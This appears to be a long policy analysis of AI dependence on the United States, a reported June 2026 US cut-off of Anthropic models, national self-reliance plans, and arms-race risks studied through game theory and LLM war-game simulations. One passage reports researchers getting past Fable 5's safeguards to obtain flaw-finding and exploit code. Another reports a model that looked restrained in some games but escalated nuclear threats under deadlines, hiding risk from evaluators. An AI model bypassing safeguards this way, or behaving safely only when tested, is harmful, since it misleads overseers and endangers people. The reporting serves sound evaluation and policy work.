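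The leader may use the threat of a cut-off without ever carrying it out. Suppose the chance of a cut-off is 5 per cent, but the United States also demands trade or military concessions that cost the ally 8 a year. Reliance then costs 5 + 8 = 13, so the ally should build even though the chance is below 10 per cent. To keep this customer in the long run, the United States must keep its demands below 10 − 100p, which is 8 if the chance of a cut-off is 2 per cent, 5 if it is 5 per cent, and zero if it is 10 per cent. A reliable supplier therefore has more leverage in the long run than an erratic one. The reverse may be true in the short run, because an ally that needs five years to build a substitute might concede almost anything to avoid losing access next week.

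### The followers' own problem

Suppose three allies decide that they can no longer rely on the United States. If each builds its own system, they pay 30 a year in total. A shared system might do the same work for 10, or about 3.3 each. But each would then depend on its partners, and if q is the yearly chance that they cut it off, sharing costs it 3.3 + 100q on average. The table assumes a 15 per cent chance of an American cut-off:

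| Choice | Yearly cost to each ally |
|---|---|
| Rely on the United States | 15 |
| Build alone | 10 |
| Share, with a 2% chance that partners cut it off | 5.3 |
| Share, with a 10% chance that partners cut it off | 13.3 |

Sharing is better than building alone only if q is below about 6.7 per cent. The allies were willing to rely on the United States at any risk below 10 per cent, so they need to trust one another more than they needed to trust it. If the shared system needs all three, they are in an assurance game, in which each would like to join if the others will. But a government that expects a partner to drop out should build alone, so all three can each pay 10 to build alone when they could have paid 3.3 to share.

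The allies also have to decide who pays. If the system is an open model that anyone can use, each ally would like to pay nothing while the other two fund it at 5 each, which is still cheaper for them than building alone. The three could prevent this by locking out anyone who doesn't contribute, but the country that hosts the computers could then lock out a paying partner too, so the allies would again have to worry about a cut-off.

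If each partner had a copy of the model's weights, no host could take the model away. But each would still need enough chips to run its copy, which would reduce the savings. The partners would also have to agree on which languages and military uses to put first, and whose companies get the contracts. European countries already have institutions through which they could plan a shared system, and Keohane's argument suggests that this is an advantage. Countries without such institutions would have to create them while building the AI, and may find it easier to build alone, even at three times the price.

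### Would self-reliance make the race worse?

The best argument for keeping AI under American leadership is that one dominant supplier could make others behave safely. Aschenbrenner wanted a US-led alliance of democracies to use its advantage in AI to enforce safety rules on everyone else. His model was the nuclear bargain, in which countries accepted limits on the spread of weapons in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Under a similar bargain for AI, countries might get access to American models if they promised not to train dangerous ones.

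More independent developers would make such a bargain harder to keep. If each developer were 90 per cent likely to honour an agreement, independently of the others, two would both honour it 81 per cent of the time, but all five in a group of five would do so only 59 per cent of the time. Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding competitors usually makes a race more dangerous. Each new developer adds a laboratory that thieves could steal from, and each new national data centre is another site that could be attacked. Clancy and Naugle, who mention Iran's drone attacks on data centres, expect rivals to target each other's electricity, water and chips if an arms race begins.

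But the bargain works only if a country that gives up its own programme can be sure of getting AI even during a quarrel with Washington. If the United States uses access as leverage in unrelated disputes, it weakens its best means of persuading others not to build their own AI. Aschenbrenner's plan therefore requires the United States to be more reliable towards its allies than it is now.

Self-reliance could also reduce the danger from the leader itself. If the United States controlled everyone's AI, it could press its allies to join a race they thought reckless, or to accept terms unrelated to safety. Allies with usable systems of their own could refuse. Coming first would also bring less power, because fewer customers would depend on the winner, and this would make restraint easier to sustain. But self-reliant allies could also refuse to join a pause, and Washington would find it harder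 to get their help with export controls.

How self-reliance affects the race depends on what countries build. A government that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has some protection against a cut-off and adds almost nothing to the race at the frontier, whereas one that trains its own frontier model, and cuts its testing to catch up, becomes another competitor. If countries followed Späth's advice to avoid a frontier contest they cannot win, self-reliance would be cheaper for most of them and less dangerous for everyone else, provided that good open models remain available. Without such models, a country that distrusts Washington will have to choose between accepting the risk of a cut-off and joining the race.

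## How far have countries moved towards AI self-reliance since the US cut-off of June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred all foreigners from two of the most capable American AI models, and 18 days later it lifted the ban. Politicians in allied countries took this as a warning that they needed AI of their own. Several governments have since announced new funding, suppliers or partnerships, but many of these plans were under way before June, and none has yet produced a substitute for the best American models.

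### The cut-off and its reversal

Few foreigners could use Anthropic's best hacking model even before the ban. Most of the organizations that got Mythos Preview in April were American, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, though Britain's AISI could also test it. On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public, with smaller AI systems blocking requests that look like hacking.

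At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and confirmed that it came from the Commerce Department.

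The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave weaker models the same tasks, several found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from China, and every model tested could write the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, Amazon's method got nothing dangerous out of Fable that weaker models couldn't provide. However, the order also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. Officials may also have feared that a China-linked group would use the method to reach Mythos's abilities, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s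 Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* cautions that this account comes from anonymous sources.

On 26 June the government restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. It had also trained a new safeguard that blocks Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests.

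An outage of less than three weeks costs a country far less than a national AI programme. Allies had more reason to worry about how Washington had behaved than about the outage itself. The order made no exception for friendly countries, and Americans got Mythos 5 back first. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). An ally can't assume that those interests will always match its own. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* adds that the Commerce Department can withdraw access again, and that government concerns also forced OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. The risk therefore extends beyond Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon.

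### Did the EU have access to Mythos?

Early reports differ on whether the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, already had a deal when the order came. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA was set to get Mythos. According to CPO Magazine, Anthropic confirmed the next day that ENISA would be among 150 new organizations in some 15 countries. But Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported that an ENISA official said the agency had no active access, and that the EU still had to set up a secure way to use the model.

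These accounts are compatible because the offer came in late May, but ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only about three months later, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. By then there was a newer version, 5.1, which ENISA did not get. According to an insider, Britain's AISI did not get it either. Washington was responsible for only part of the delay, since Anthropic and the EU also spent months arguing over the terms. European companies and researchers, by contrast, lost a model they were already using, Fable, on 12 June.

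### What governments have done

The largest plan is the EU's technological sovereignty package, which the European Commission presented on 3 June. It contains two proposed laws, one on chips and one on cloud computing and AI. Its headline figure is €422 billion over the next decade, which Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) breaks down into €200 billion for data centres, €120 billion for semiconductors, €100 billion for cloud computing, AI and very large computing sites called gigafactories, and €2 billion for open-source software. Most of this is money the Commission hopes to attract, and it has not settled where the money will come from.

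Even if all the money arrived, the package would provide about $49 billion a year. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) forecasts that five American companies will invest more than $700 billion in 2026 alone. The package would also do little to steer governments towards European suppliers. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reported that only about 10 per cent of public cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said that the Commission had weakened it under American pressure.

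On 30 July the Commission moved part of the plan forward by inviting bids to build up to seven gigafactories. The EU and national governments are to provide up to €10 billion, and private investors at least €20 billion. The first gigafactory should open around the middle of 2028.

Some security agencies are changing suppliers. On 16 June the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that the domestic intelligence agency, the DGSI, would replace data-analysis software from the American company Palantir with software from the French company ChapsVision. Palantir replied that its contract, renewed in late 2025 for several years, was still in force. Lecornu's office then said the agency would keep using Palantir until the French tools were ready, probably for several years, according to Landauro's *French domestic spy agency ditches Palantir for local rival, PM says*. Germany's domestic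 intelligence service had also chosen ChapsVision, and the German military has said it will stop using Palantir. The military has been pressing for a secure cloud to which no foreign company has structural access, according to The Next Web's *France's intelligence service is dropping Palantir for a homegrown rival*.

Lecornu also promised €655 million for AI through 2030, including an assistant for state employees that runs on models from the French company Mistral. At the rate Brookings gives, the five American companies spend that much in under ten hours.

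Defence AI was growing before the cut-off. Venture-backed start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion for defence technology between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024, according to Bego (2026) in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*. Canada has already become the first country outside the EU to join the EU's joint defence-purchasing scheme, so Canadian companies can bid for contracts under the scheme, according to RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*.

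Canada has been especially active. In October its government said it was buying a stake in Cohere, a Toronto company that builds models for businesses and governments (AFP, *Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech sovereignty*, 2026). The government has committed C$2 billion to computing power, while Meta plans to spend C$13 billion on a single data centre in Alberta, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*.

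Joint projects have led to many meetings but little new hardware. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, went to Berlin in early November to advance what his department calls "AI sovereignty". EconoTimes' *Solomon’s Berlin Meetings Put Canada-Germany AI Cooperation in Focus* (2026) found that the talks brought no new funding terms or deadlines. A week later, Canada signed a declaration on AI safety and security with other governments and with developers including Mistral and Cohere. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) noted that Anthropic and OpenAI also signed, so the declaration is hardly a step away from American AI.

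Britain has set up a Sovereign AI unit that invests in companies much like a venture capital firm. According to the Bennett School (2026), it has invested in Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs with AI. Google's parent company founded Isomorphic, which shows how hard it is to find a promising British AI company without American ties.

### What did the cut-off cause?

The best evidence that the cut-off mattered is Lecornu's statement that France could not depend on the goodwill of partners who could cut off access, "as we have seen in recent days". Großwald's *France's DGSI Drops Palantir for ChapsVision After a US AI-Access Restriction* concludes that France dropped Palantir because of the American order.

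But the announcement came only four days after the order, and French agencies had picked ChapsVision through a partnership that began in 2022. According to SOFX, Lecornu's office described the 2025 renewal with Palantir as a stopgap from the start. *Europe's answer to Palantir?* (Koschyk and Joslyn, 2026) reported that Germany's domestic intelligence service was already turning Palantir down in May. The cut-off didn't create the policy, though it probably helped Lecornu choose when to announce it and make the case for it.

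Other decisions made after 12 June have similar histories:

| Decision after the cut-off | What came before it |
|---|---|
| France replaces Palantir at the DGSI (June) | Partnership with ChapsVision from 2022 |
| EU invites bids for gigafactories (July) | Plan announced in February 2025 |
| Canada buys a stake in Cohere (October) | C$240 million of public money promised to Cohere in December 2024 |

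If the cut-off had sharply changed governments' priorities, public funding should have risen afterwards. Brookings finds that public funding for the gigafactories has fallen since the EU first announced them. Canada's stake in Cohere is a better sign of changed priorities, since buying part of a company goes further than giving it a grant. The Council on Foreign Relations lists the cut-off among Canada's motives, along with a trade war with the United States.

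American unreliability may still have mattered despite the early dates, because the cut-off was only one instance of it. Nolan cites unexpected tariffs and the demand that Denmark surrender Greenland. In January, five months before the cut-off, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, urged other countries to avoid having to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies. The years before June therefore give hegemonic stability theory some support, but there is little sign that the cut-off itself changed governments' behaviour much.

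Some motives for self-reliance had nothing to do with the risk of a cut-off. A US law of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that American companies store abroad. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), published in February, found that this law was pushing countries towards their own cloud services. Governments also want jobs and tax revenue from AI. Canada, for example, has long seen American companies profit from its research.

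The strongest evidence against a break with Washington is the growth of Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other things AI needs. The EU and several European governments signed up in late June, while Fable was still switched off. France had at first opposed the EU joining. By September the group had 24 signatories, including Japan and South Korea.

Joining Pax Silica makes sense for a government that distrusts Washington but will need American chips for years. An ally without a substitute may concede a great deal in the short run to keep what it has (see the last section). A.J. Bhadelia, a Cohere executive, told Axios that governments would join it, work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't".

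Washington may make that harder. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter, which Brookings describes in detail. The draft says a country could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organization, but the draft does not mention China, and its wording could also cover a project among allies. The draft is undated, and Reuters could not establish whether it would be sent.

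### Did Europe shut itself out?

President Trump blamed Europe for its position. He told Axios that Europeans were "losing their way entrepreneurially" and criticized Britain for leaving North Sea energy unused. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, also complained that Britain had put safety rules ahead of building competitive AI.

Much of this is true. High energy costs, a shortage of capital and regulation have slowed data centre construction in Europe, and Mistral's models lag behind the best American ones. Brookings, which is far more sympathetic to European independence than Trump is, also thinks Europe has relied too much on regulation while member states compete over where to put computers and whose companies to favour. Europe would have had less to fear from the order if it had had better models of its own.

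But European policy doesn't explain the order itself, which applied equally to Britain, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. Those countries regulate AI very differently from the EU and from one another. Europe's choices explain why it had no good substitute, and perhaps some of ENISA's long wait, since the EU had to arrange a secure way to use Mythos.

### Five ways to depend less

Brookings and Chatham House agree with Späth that full self-reliance is out of reach for almost every country. The United States and China together have roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to an Epoch AI figure cited by Nolan, or about 80 per cent by Kahl's figures. Japan's Noetra project, backed by 44 companies and organizations, is building models for robots and factories. It plans to run them on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so Washington could still delay the project.

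Most of the serious proposals are therefore about reducing the damage from dependence. Chatham House recommends four approaches: specialize, align, share or hedge. Building alone is a fifth:

| Option | Example | What it takes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build alone | Mistral in France | Competing with companies that spend over $700 billion a year | Weaker models that still need American chips |
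| Pool resources | EU gigafactories | Several hundred billion dollars for a wider group, by Brookings' estimate | Partners disagree over money, sites and contracts |
| Specialize | ASML in the Netherlands | Large, early investment in something others will need | The niche may lose its value, or a foreign buyer may take it |
| Align with one power | The United Arab Emirates and the United States | Capital, energy and some freedom of action | The stronger partner can change its mind |
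| Hedge | Japan, or users of Chinese open models | Almost nothing for an open model, but skilled staff and chips to run it | Security risks, and the best models may pull further ahead |

The cut-off was a rough test of these options. Alignment with the US did not protect the Emirates, which had been the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data-centre project. Emirati users lost access with everyone else, and Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, afterwards asked that trusted partners be part of such decisions. Specialization did not protect the Netherlands either. Dutch users lost Fable even though the country is home to ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

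Hedging worked better, because an order to Anthropic could not stop a model already running on another country's computers. In Anthropic's own tests, one Chinese model could find the disputed flaws. A second American supplier also helped somewhat, since the European Commission still had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. But it gives little protection against Washington, which was restricting OpenAI's next model in the same month.

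One short episode can't settle the choice. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment argue that the choice depends on how fast AI advances and how far the best systems stay ahead of cheap alternatives, a gap they call the frontier premium. While the gap is small, a country with a good open model loses little if Washington cuts it off. If AI advances quickly and American companies learn to prevent copying, the gap could become very large, and Washington would have the means and a reason to ration the best systems.

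In that case, Carnegie's researchers think, the best option for some countries may be to control something American AI companies can't do without. They think such leverage would be valuable in almost every future. Brookings agrees that the dependence is mutual, since Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lenses, memory chips and chipmaking machines. But it warns against threatening to withhold them, because that would provoke the confrontation these countries want to avoid.

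Carnegie's argument is stronger for a long dispute, in which Washington would have time to weigh the loss of ASML's machines, but Brookings's is stronger for a sudden order like June's, which officials issued in a hurry over a security scare. American export rules also limit Dutch leverage, because they cover some foreign chipmaking equipment that contains American technology. Few countries have a company comparable to ASML. Vietnam hopes to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1 to 8 per cent in ten years, which would help its economy but give it little power over Washington.

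Pooling could give countries more control than hedging does, but it is slow and expensive. Brookings estimates that a credible joint effort in AI for robots and industry would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most likely European and national sources could provide tens of billions. It recommends using public purchasing to make up some of the difference. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. Moving 1 per cent of that to shared AI projects would give them €20 billion a year in orders, twice the public money on offer for the gigafactories. But trade rules restrict favouritism towards local suppliers, and Brookings thinks Washington might respond with tougher conditions on chip sales or pressure through security ties.

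A joint project also needs somebody in charge. Brookings compares Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud project. Airbus had its own capital, responsibility for delivering aircraft, and customers with binding orders. Gaia-X had a standards association, little money and no product that anyone was clearly responsible for, and it never produced a rival to the American cloud companies. So far, Canada's partnership with Germany looks more like Gaia-X.

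*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers should compete at putting frontier AI to good use in their governments and economies. This is much cheaper than building frontier AI, and most countries are more likely to do it well. But a country that builds its hospitals and power grid around American models loses more if those models stop working. The advice is safest where a country can switch to an open model, even a worse one.

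Open models have their own risks. A regulator may reasonably refuse to let a Chinese system run a water network, whatever its price. Chatham House adds that buying from several countries can make all of them suspicious. It also says a government needs skilled engineers to fit the parts together and avoid becoming dependent on one supplier. Still, hedging is the only protection most countries could have within months. Noetra's first major model is not due until around 2028, about when the gigafactories should open.

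Few of these plans would add a competitor at the frontier. Japan is aiming at robots, and Britain has put money into drug design. The gigafactories could train large models, but the whole programme would cost about a twentieth of what the five American companies are spending this year. If distrust of American AI does bring new competitors into the race, they are likely to appear first in military AI, because a country can build self-guiding drones without a frontier model. Bego expects rising defence budgets and the push for sovereign AI to help smaller countries catch up there, and warns that the result could be rival blocs with incompatible systems and less trust.

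## What does the race cost, and what does it bring?

A race can cost states money, put poorly tested weapons into the field, leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, or start a war. Some of these losses are much better documented than others:

| Loss | Observed | Simulated | Only argued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending that cancels out | Large and growing budget requests | Payoff models | That both sides would be as safe with less |
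| Weapons fielded before adequate testing | Orders to accept more risk | Players who put off safety work, and models that give a new answer each time | That racing has already cost lives |
| Less time to decide in a crisis | Faster planning and targeting | AI models that escalate near a deadline | That AI would rush a real nuclear crisis |
| War to stop a rival's rise | Older wars in which this fear played a part | Role-play in which the side behind attacks | That AI will shift power fast enough |

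### Spending that cancels out

Two states that spend equal sums and end up no safer have wasted their money, as Britain and Russia would have done with Nicholson's two railways. But although a budget shows how much a government spends on the race, it doesn't show whether that government would have preferred mutual restraint. In deadlock, both governments could spend enormous sums and still prefer racing to a treaty.

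Arming can also convince a rival that a state is willing to fight. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* lists building weapons as one way to do this. Talk is weak evidence, because a state that would never fight gains by pretending that it would. In July 1914 Germany's secretary of state predicted "some blustering" from Russia, and Russian warnings about Serbia had little effect in Berlin. An expensive weapon is more convincing, because a state with little will to fight would be less willing to pay for it. Dual-use AI is a poor signal of this kind, because a data centre with enough civilian customers may cost its government nothing.

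Permanent arming can itself lead to war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, pointed out that a state may choose war if deterring its rival forever would cost more than fighting. Suppose two equally strong states each hold half of something worth 1 a year. A war would destroy a fifth of it and give the rest to the winner, who could then stop arming. Each state has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth an average of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 a year to each. If each spends 0.05 a year on arms, peace is worth 0.45 and both prefer it. If a race raises that spending to 0.15, peace is worth only 0.35 and both would rather fight. Spending on AI is nowhere near that level yet, even in the Pentagon's 2027 request.

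### Weapons fielded too soon

Hegseth's orders to field new models quickly show a government taking more risk, but they don't show that anyone has been harmed. To blame a race for an accident, an investigator would need to find that more testing would have caught the fault, and that this testing was skipped out of fear of a rival.

Few accidents come with evidence of that kind. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American jet, killing three airmen. The Patriot can pick out and engage targets largely by itself, so this is the sort of error people fear from military AI. But the system had been in service since the 1980s, so a rush to beat a rival probably didn't cause the error. Armed forces also keep many accidents secret, so it is hard to judge from public cases how often they happen.

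The evidence is better on what a hurried test would miss. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight American and Chinese models, varying which country had to decide. In about half the scenarios, a nuclear-armed state faces a crisis and the model recommends one of five courses: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using it, threatening nuclear force, or using it. The researchers asked every question five times and shuffled the options each time. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. On 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others.

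Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five when it reads a particular report. A tester who asks once has an 80 per cent chance of missing this. Asking five times reduces the chance to 33 per cent, and asking twenty times to about 1 per cent. Careful testing takes time, which a racing government is trying to save. Consistency isn't enough either, because Google's Gemini, the most consistent model on the crisis questions, also recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other model.

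### Less time to decide

According to Admiral Cooper's account of the war with Iran, AI has already sped up military planning. Nobody yet knows whether that speed would push leaders into worse decisions in a nuclear crisis. All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that people will stay in control of the use of nuclear weapons, but their staffs may still ask AI models for assessments and options.

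Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. They moved at the same time and had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Neither side ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and strikes.

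Twelve of the games had a deadline, which changed one model's behaviour sharply. Without a deadline, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost all four of its games against the other models. With one, it won six out of eight, and the median of its highest escalation in each game rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000. Opponents that had come to predict restraint failed to predict this escalation. An evaluator who had watched only the games without deadlines would have judged the model safe.

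The comparison is only suggestive, because the deadlines came with different crises and other details of the stories may have mattered. Some prompts included a warning that the player's opportunity might not come again, which encourages an attack. The simulation also randomly replaced some moves with more aggressive ones to imitate accidents. These replacements twice led to all-out nuclear war after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme move.

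In the only game without nuclear use, GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns. Neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, although one slowly lost territory. The model's restraint prevented nuclear use when its opponent was also restrained, but failed against opponents that exploited it, much as in an assurance game.

Jensen and colleagues found that every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its crisis answers. Payne's 95 per cent is so much higher partly because it counts games, each with many decisions. The games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions between two players, so a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use at each decision would produce it in about 47 per cent of games. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as an opponent that retaliates and a story that raises the stakes every turn. A rate per answer therefore greatly understates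 the danger in a long crisis, while a rate per game depends heavily on how the designer wrote the crisis.

Models are not always hawkish. Asked whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, they nearly always said no. Two of them rejected arms control agreements about 70 per cent of the time, but they could only accept or refuse. When the researchers reran a few of the arms control questions with a "none of the above" option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 cases, each time proposing conditional cooperation. Much of the apparent hostility to arms control may therefore be due to the two-option format.

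Cobben and colleagues used simpler games. They gave 15 models 1,535 stories about dangerous situations, and each model played against a copy of itself. The two players reached the best joint outcome in 47 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas, 57 per cent of assurance games and 77 per cent of games of chicken. In the example about autonomous strike drones, Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate. When the researchers showed only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemmas, without the stories, the models defected about 91 per cent of the time. Another AI model wrote the stories, so they may be tidier than real disputes.

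In the game of chicken, collisions rose from 6 to 26 per cent when the two models could exchange messages first, because a model that predicted the other would swerve often drove straight on. An AI adviser that behaved this way could do serious damage in a crisis where both governments are trying to signal that they will back down.

These tests differ greatly from real wartime decisions. A president has human advisers, secret intelligence and a family that might die in the war. A deployed system would have its own instructions and documents, and newer models have since replaced the ones in these studies. None of the three studies had people answer the same questions, though Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China war game in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. The results are a good reason not to trust a model's advice after one test, but we can't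 use them to estimate how likely a nuclear war is.

### War to stop a rival's rise

Because war destroys part of what states are fighting over, there is usually a bargain that both sides would prefer to war. One reason they sometimes fail to reach it, according to Fearon, is a commitment problem, in which a state can't bind itself to a promise it will later have reason to break. The problem is worst when power is shifting. A rising state may sincerely offer not to exploit its future strength, but its rival knows that nobody will be able to hold it to the offer.

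In a short example based on Powell's version of the model, two states, A and B, are dividing something worth 1 a year. Each year counts for 0.9 times as much as the year before, so the whole stream is worth 10. A war would destroy a fifth of it and give the rest to the winner for good. B has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war today and a 70 per cent chance from next year.

If A attacks now, it gets 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6 on average. If A waits, B will be able to get 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year by fighting, so A will have to concede that much and keep 0.44. Even if B lets A have everything this year, waiting is worth at most

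1 + 0.9 × (0.44 × 10) = 4.96.

A therefore attacks, although both states would do better if B took only 0.35 a year forever. A would then get 6.5 and B 3.5, compared with 5.6 and 2.4 from a war. But from next year B could demand 0.56 and A would have to agree, so A cannot rely on B's promise to settle for 0.35.

In this example A fears the peace it will have to accept as it declines, not a later attack by B. Fearon stressed that this is what a declining state fears, and he gave the 1991 Gulf War as an illustration. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would still not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained enormous influence over the price of oil.

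The shift has to be large and fast. If B's chance of winning rose only to 50 per cent, waiting would be worth up to 6.4 and A could keep the peace. The turning point is about 61 per cent. For very patient states, Powell's general condition for war is

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth, an increase of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If it destroys half or more, no increase is large enough, which is some comfort to nuclear powers.

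However, a state can try to stop an AI project without an all-out war. If sabotage destroyed only 2 per cent of the prize, an increase of little more than 2 points would be enough to justify it under the formula. The model exaggerates the temptation because it assumes that fighting settles the dispute for good, whereas a company can rebuild a wrecked data centre. Even so, the low threshold helps explain why Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage. The victim might retaliate, and the small attack could then lead to a large war that neither side would have started deliberately.

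An online essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's reasoning to the period before one state develops superintelligence and concludes that the risk of war is significant. That follows if AI is about to bring a decisive advantage, as Aschenbrenner expects, but not if it brings only self-guiding drones or faster planning, which spread to both sides and shift the balance of power more slowly. The two governments also have to see the shift coming, and it isn't clear that Washington and Beijing agree that one is coming.

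The historical evidence moderately supports the argument. The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914 German leaders feared that Russia's army would soon be much stronger, which would let Russia press Austria-Hungary harder in the Balkans. Yet they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Fearon concluded that the fear of decline made German leaders more willing to risk war, but probably would not have led to war without other causes, such as misjudgement of Russia's resolve.

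### What players do when they fall behind

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, in which players act out an AI race. The games took place between September 2020 and July 2024, most with 8 to 12 players. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. On each turn, a team makes up to two policy moves it invents and decides how to divide its AI research. Teams choose without seeing what the others chose, and they can keep their moves secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes with dice, as the teams approach an AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did.

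In "quite a few games", the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from reaching that point. Typically, a government and its national company launched a joint cyberattack to halt or steal the leader's research. Some games turned into conventional war and a few into nuclear war, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't give a count. Late talks under time pressure usually failed, and in the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop the technology together, someone usually cheated. Some players paused earlier, and their games often went better. But no team delayed deployment of the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitators offered the choice in almost every game.

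These attacks fit the theory of preventive war well. The facilitators came to believe that a good outcome often required an earlier agreement that the winner would leave other governments independent. They also asked what would stop the winner from breaking that agreement, which is B's problem in the example.

The game encouraged some of this behaviour. Its designers made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, and they let teams win by accumulating military or cyber power. Players also knew that the game was about to end, so they wouldn't have to live with the consequences of an attack for decades, as a real government would. The people who designed the game also ran it, judged the moves and wrote the study, and they had written records of only 17 games. Most players came from Europe or the United States, so attacks by "Chinese" leaders usually reflected how Westerners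 imagined Chinese leaders would act.

Role-play is good for finding moves that planners have overlooked, such as a theft on the last turn that makes years of careful research useless to the side that did it, but it can't show how often real governments would make them. Most games included players who worked on AI or were training to, so ignorance of the danger doesn't easily explain why nobody delayed, but the players also faced no real consequences from a catastrophe in the game.

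### What the race can bring

The model of preventive war also gives a good argument for racing. Suppose that A keeps up with B's AI programme, so that B's chance of winning rises to 50 per cent rather than 70. If this costs A 0.05 a year, or 0.5 in total, waiting is worth up to 5.9, compared with 5.6 for attacking. A's spending then prevents a war, even though the two states' efforts seem to cancel out if we look only at their budgets. The argument fails if A overshoots, because B then becomes the declining state with a reason to attack.

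Holding back alone can be dangerous, as GPT-5.2's four defeats suggest, and Britain's dealings with Hitler are a far more serious example. In 1938 British officials still thought that Hitler might be satisfied with Austria and the German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. Days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". Powell used the case to show that learning more about a rival can make war more likely, if a state finds that it would rather fight than make the concessions needed for peace. Mutual restraint isn't possible with such a rival, and an arms race may be well worthwhile. This is the best argument for the policy that Dodge and Hochberg recommend towards China, but it needs better evidence about Beijing's aims than they provide.

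Some of the benefits reach the rival too. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox protect Chinese users as well as American ones, so a race to find flaws can leave both countries safer if the finders report them. If two states each spend $1 billion repairing widely used software, each benefits from the other's work. If they spend it collecting flaws to use in attacks, each may end up less secure despite having more weapons.

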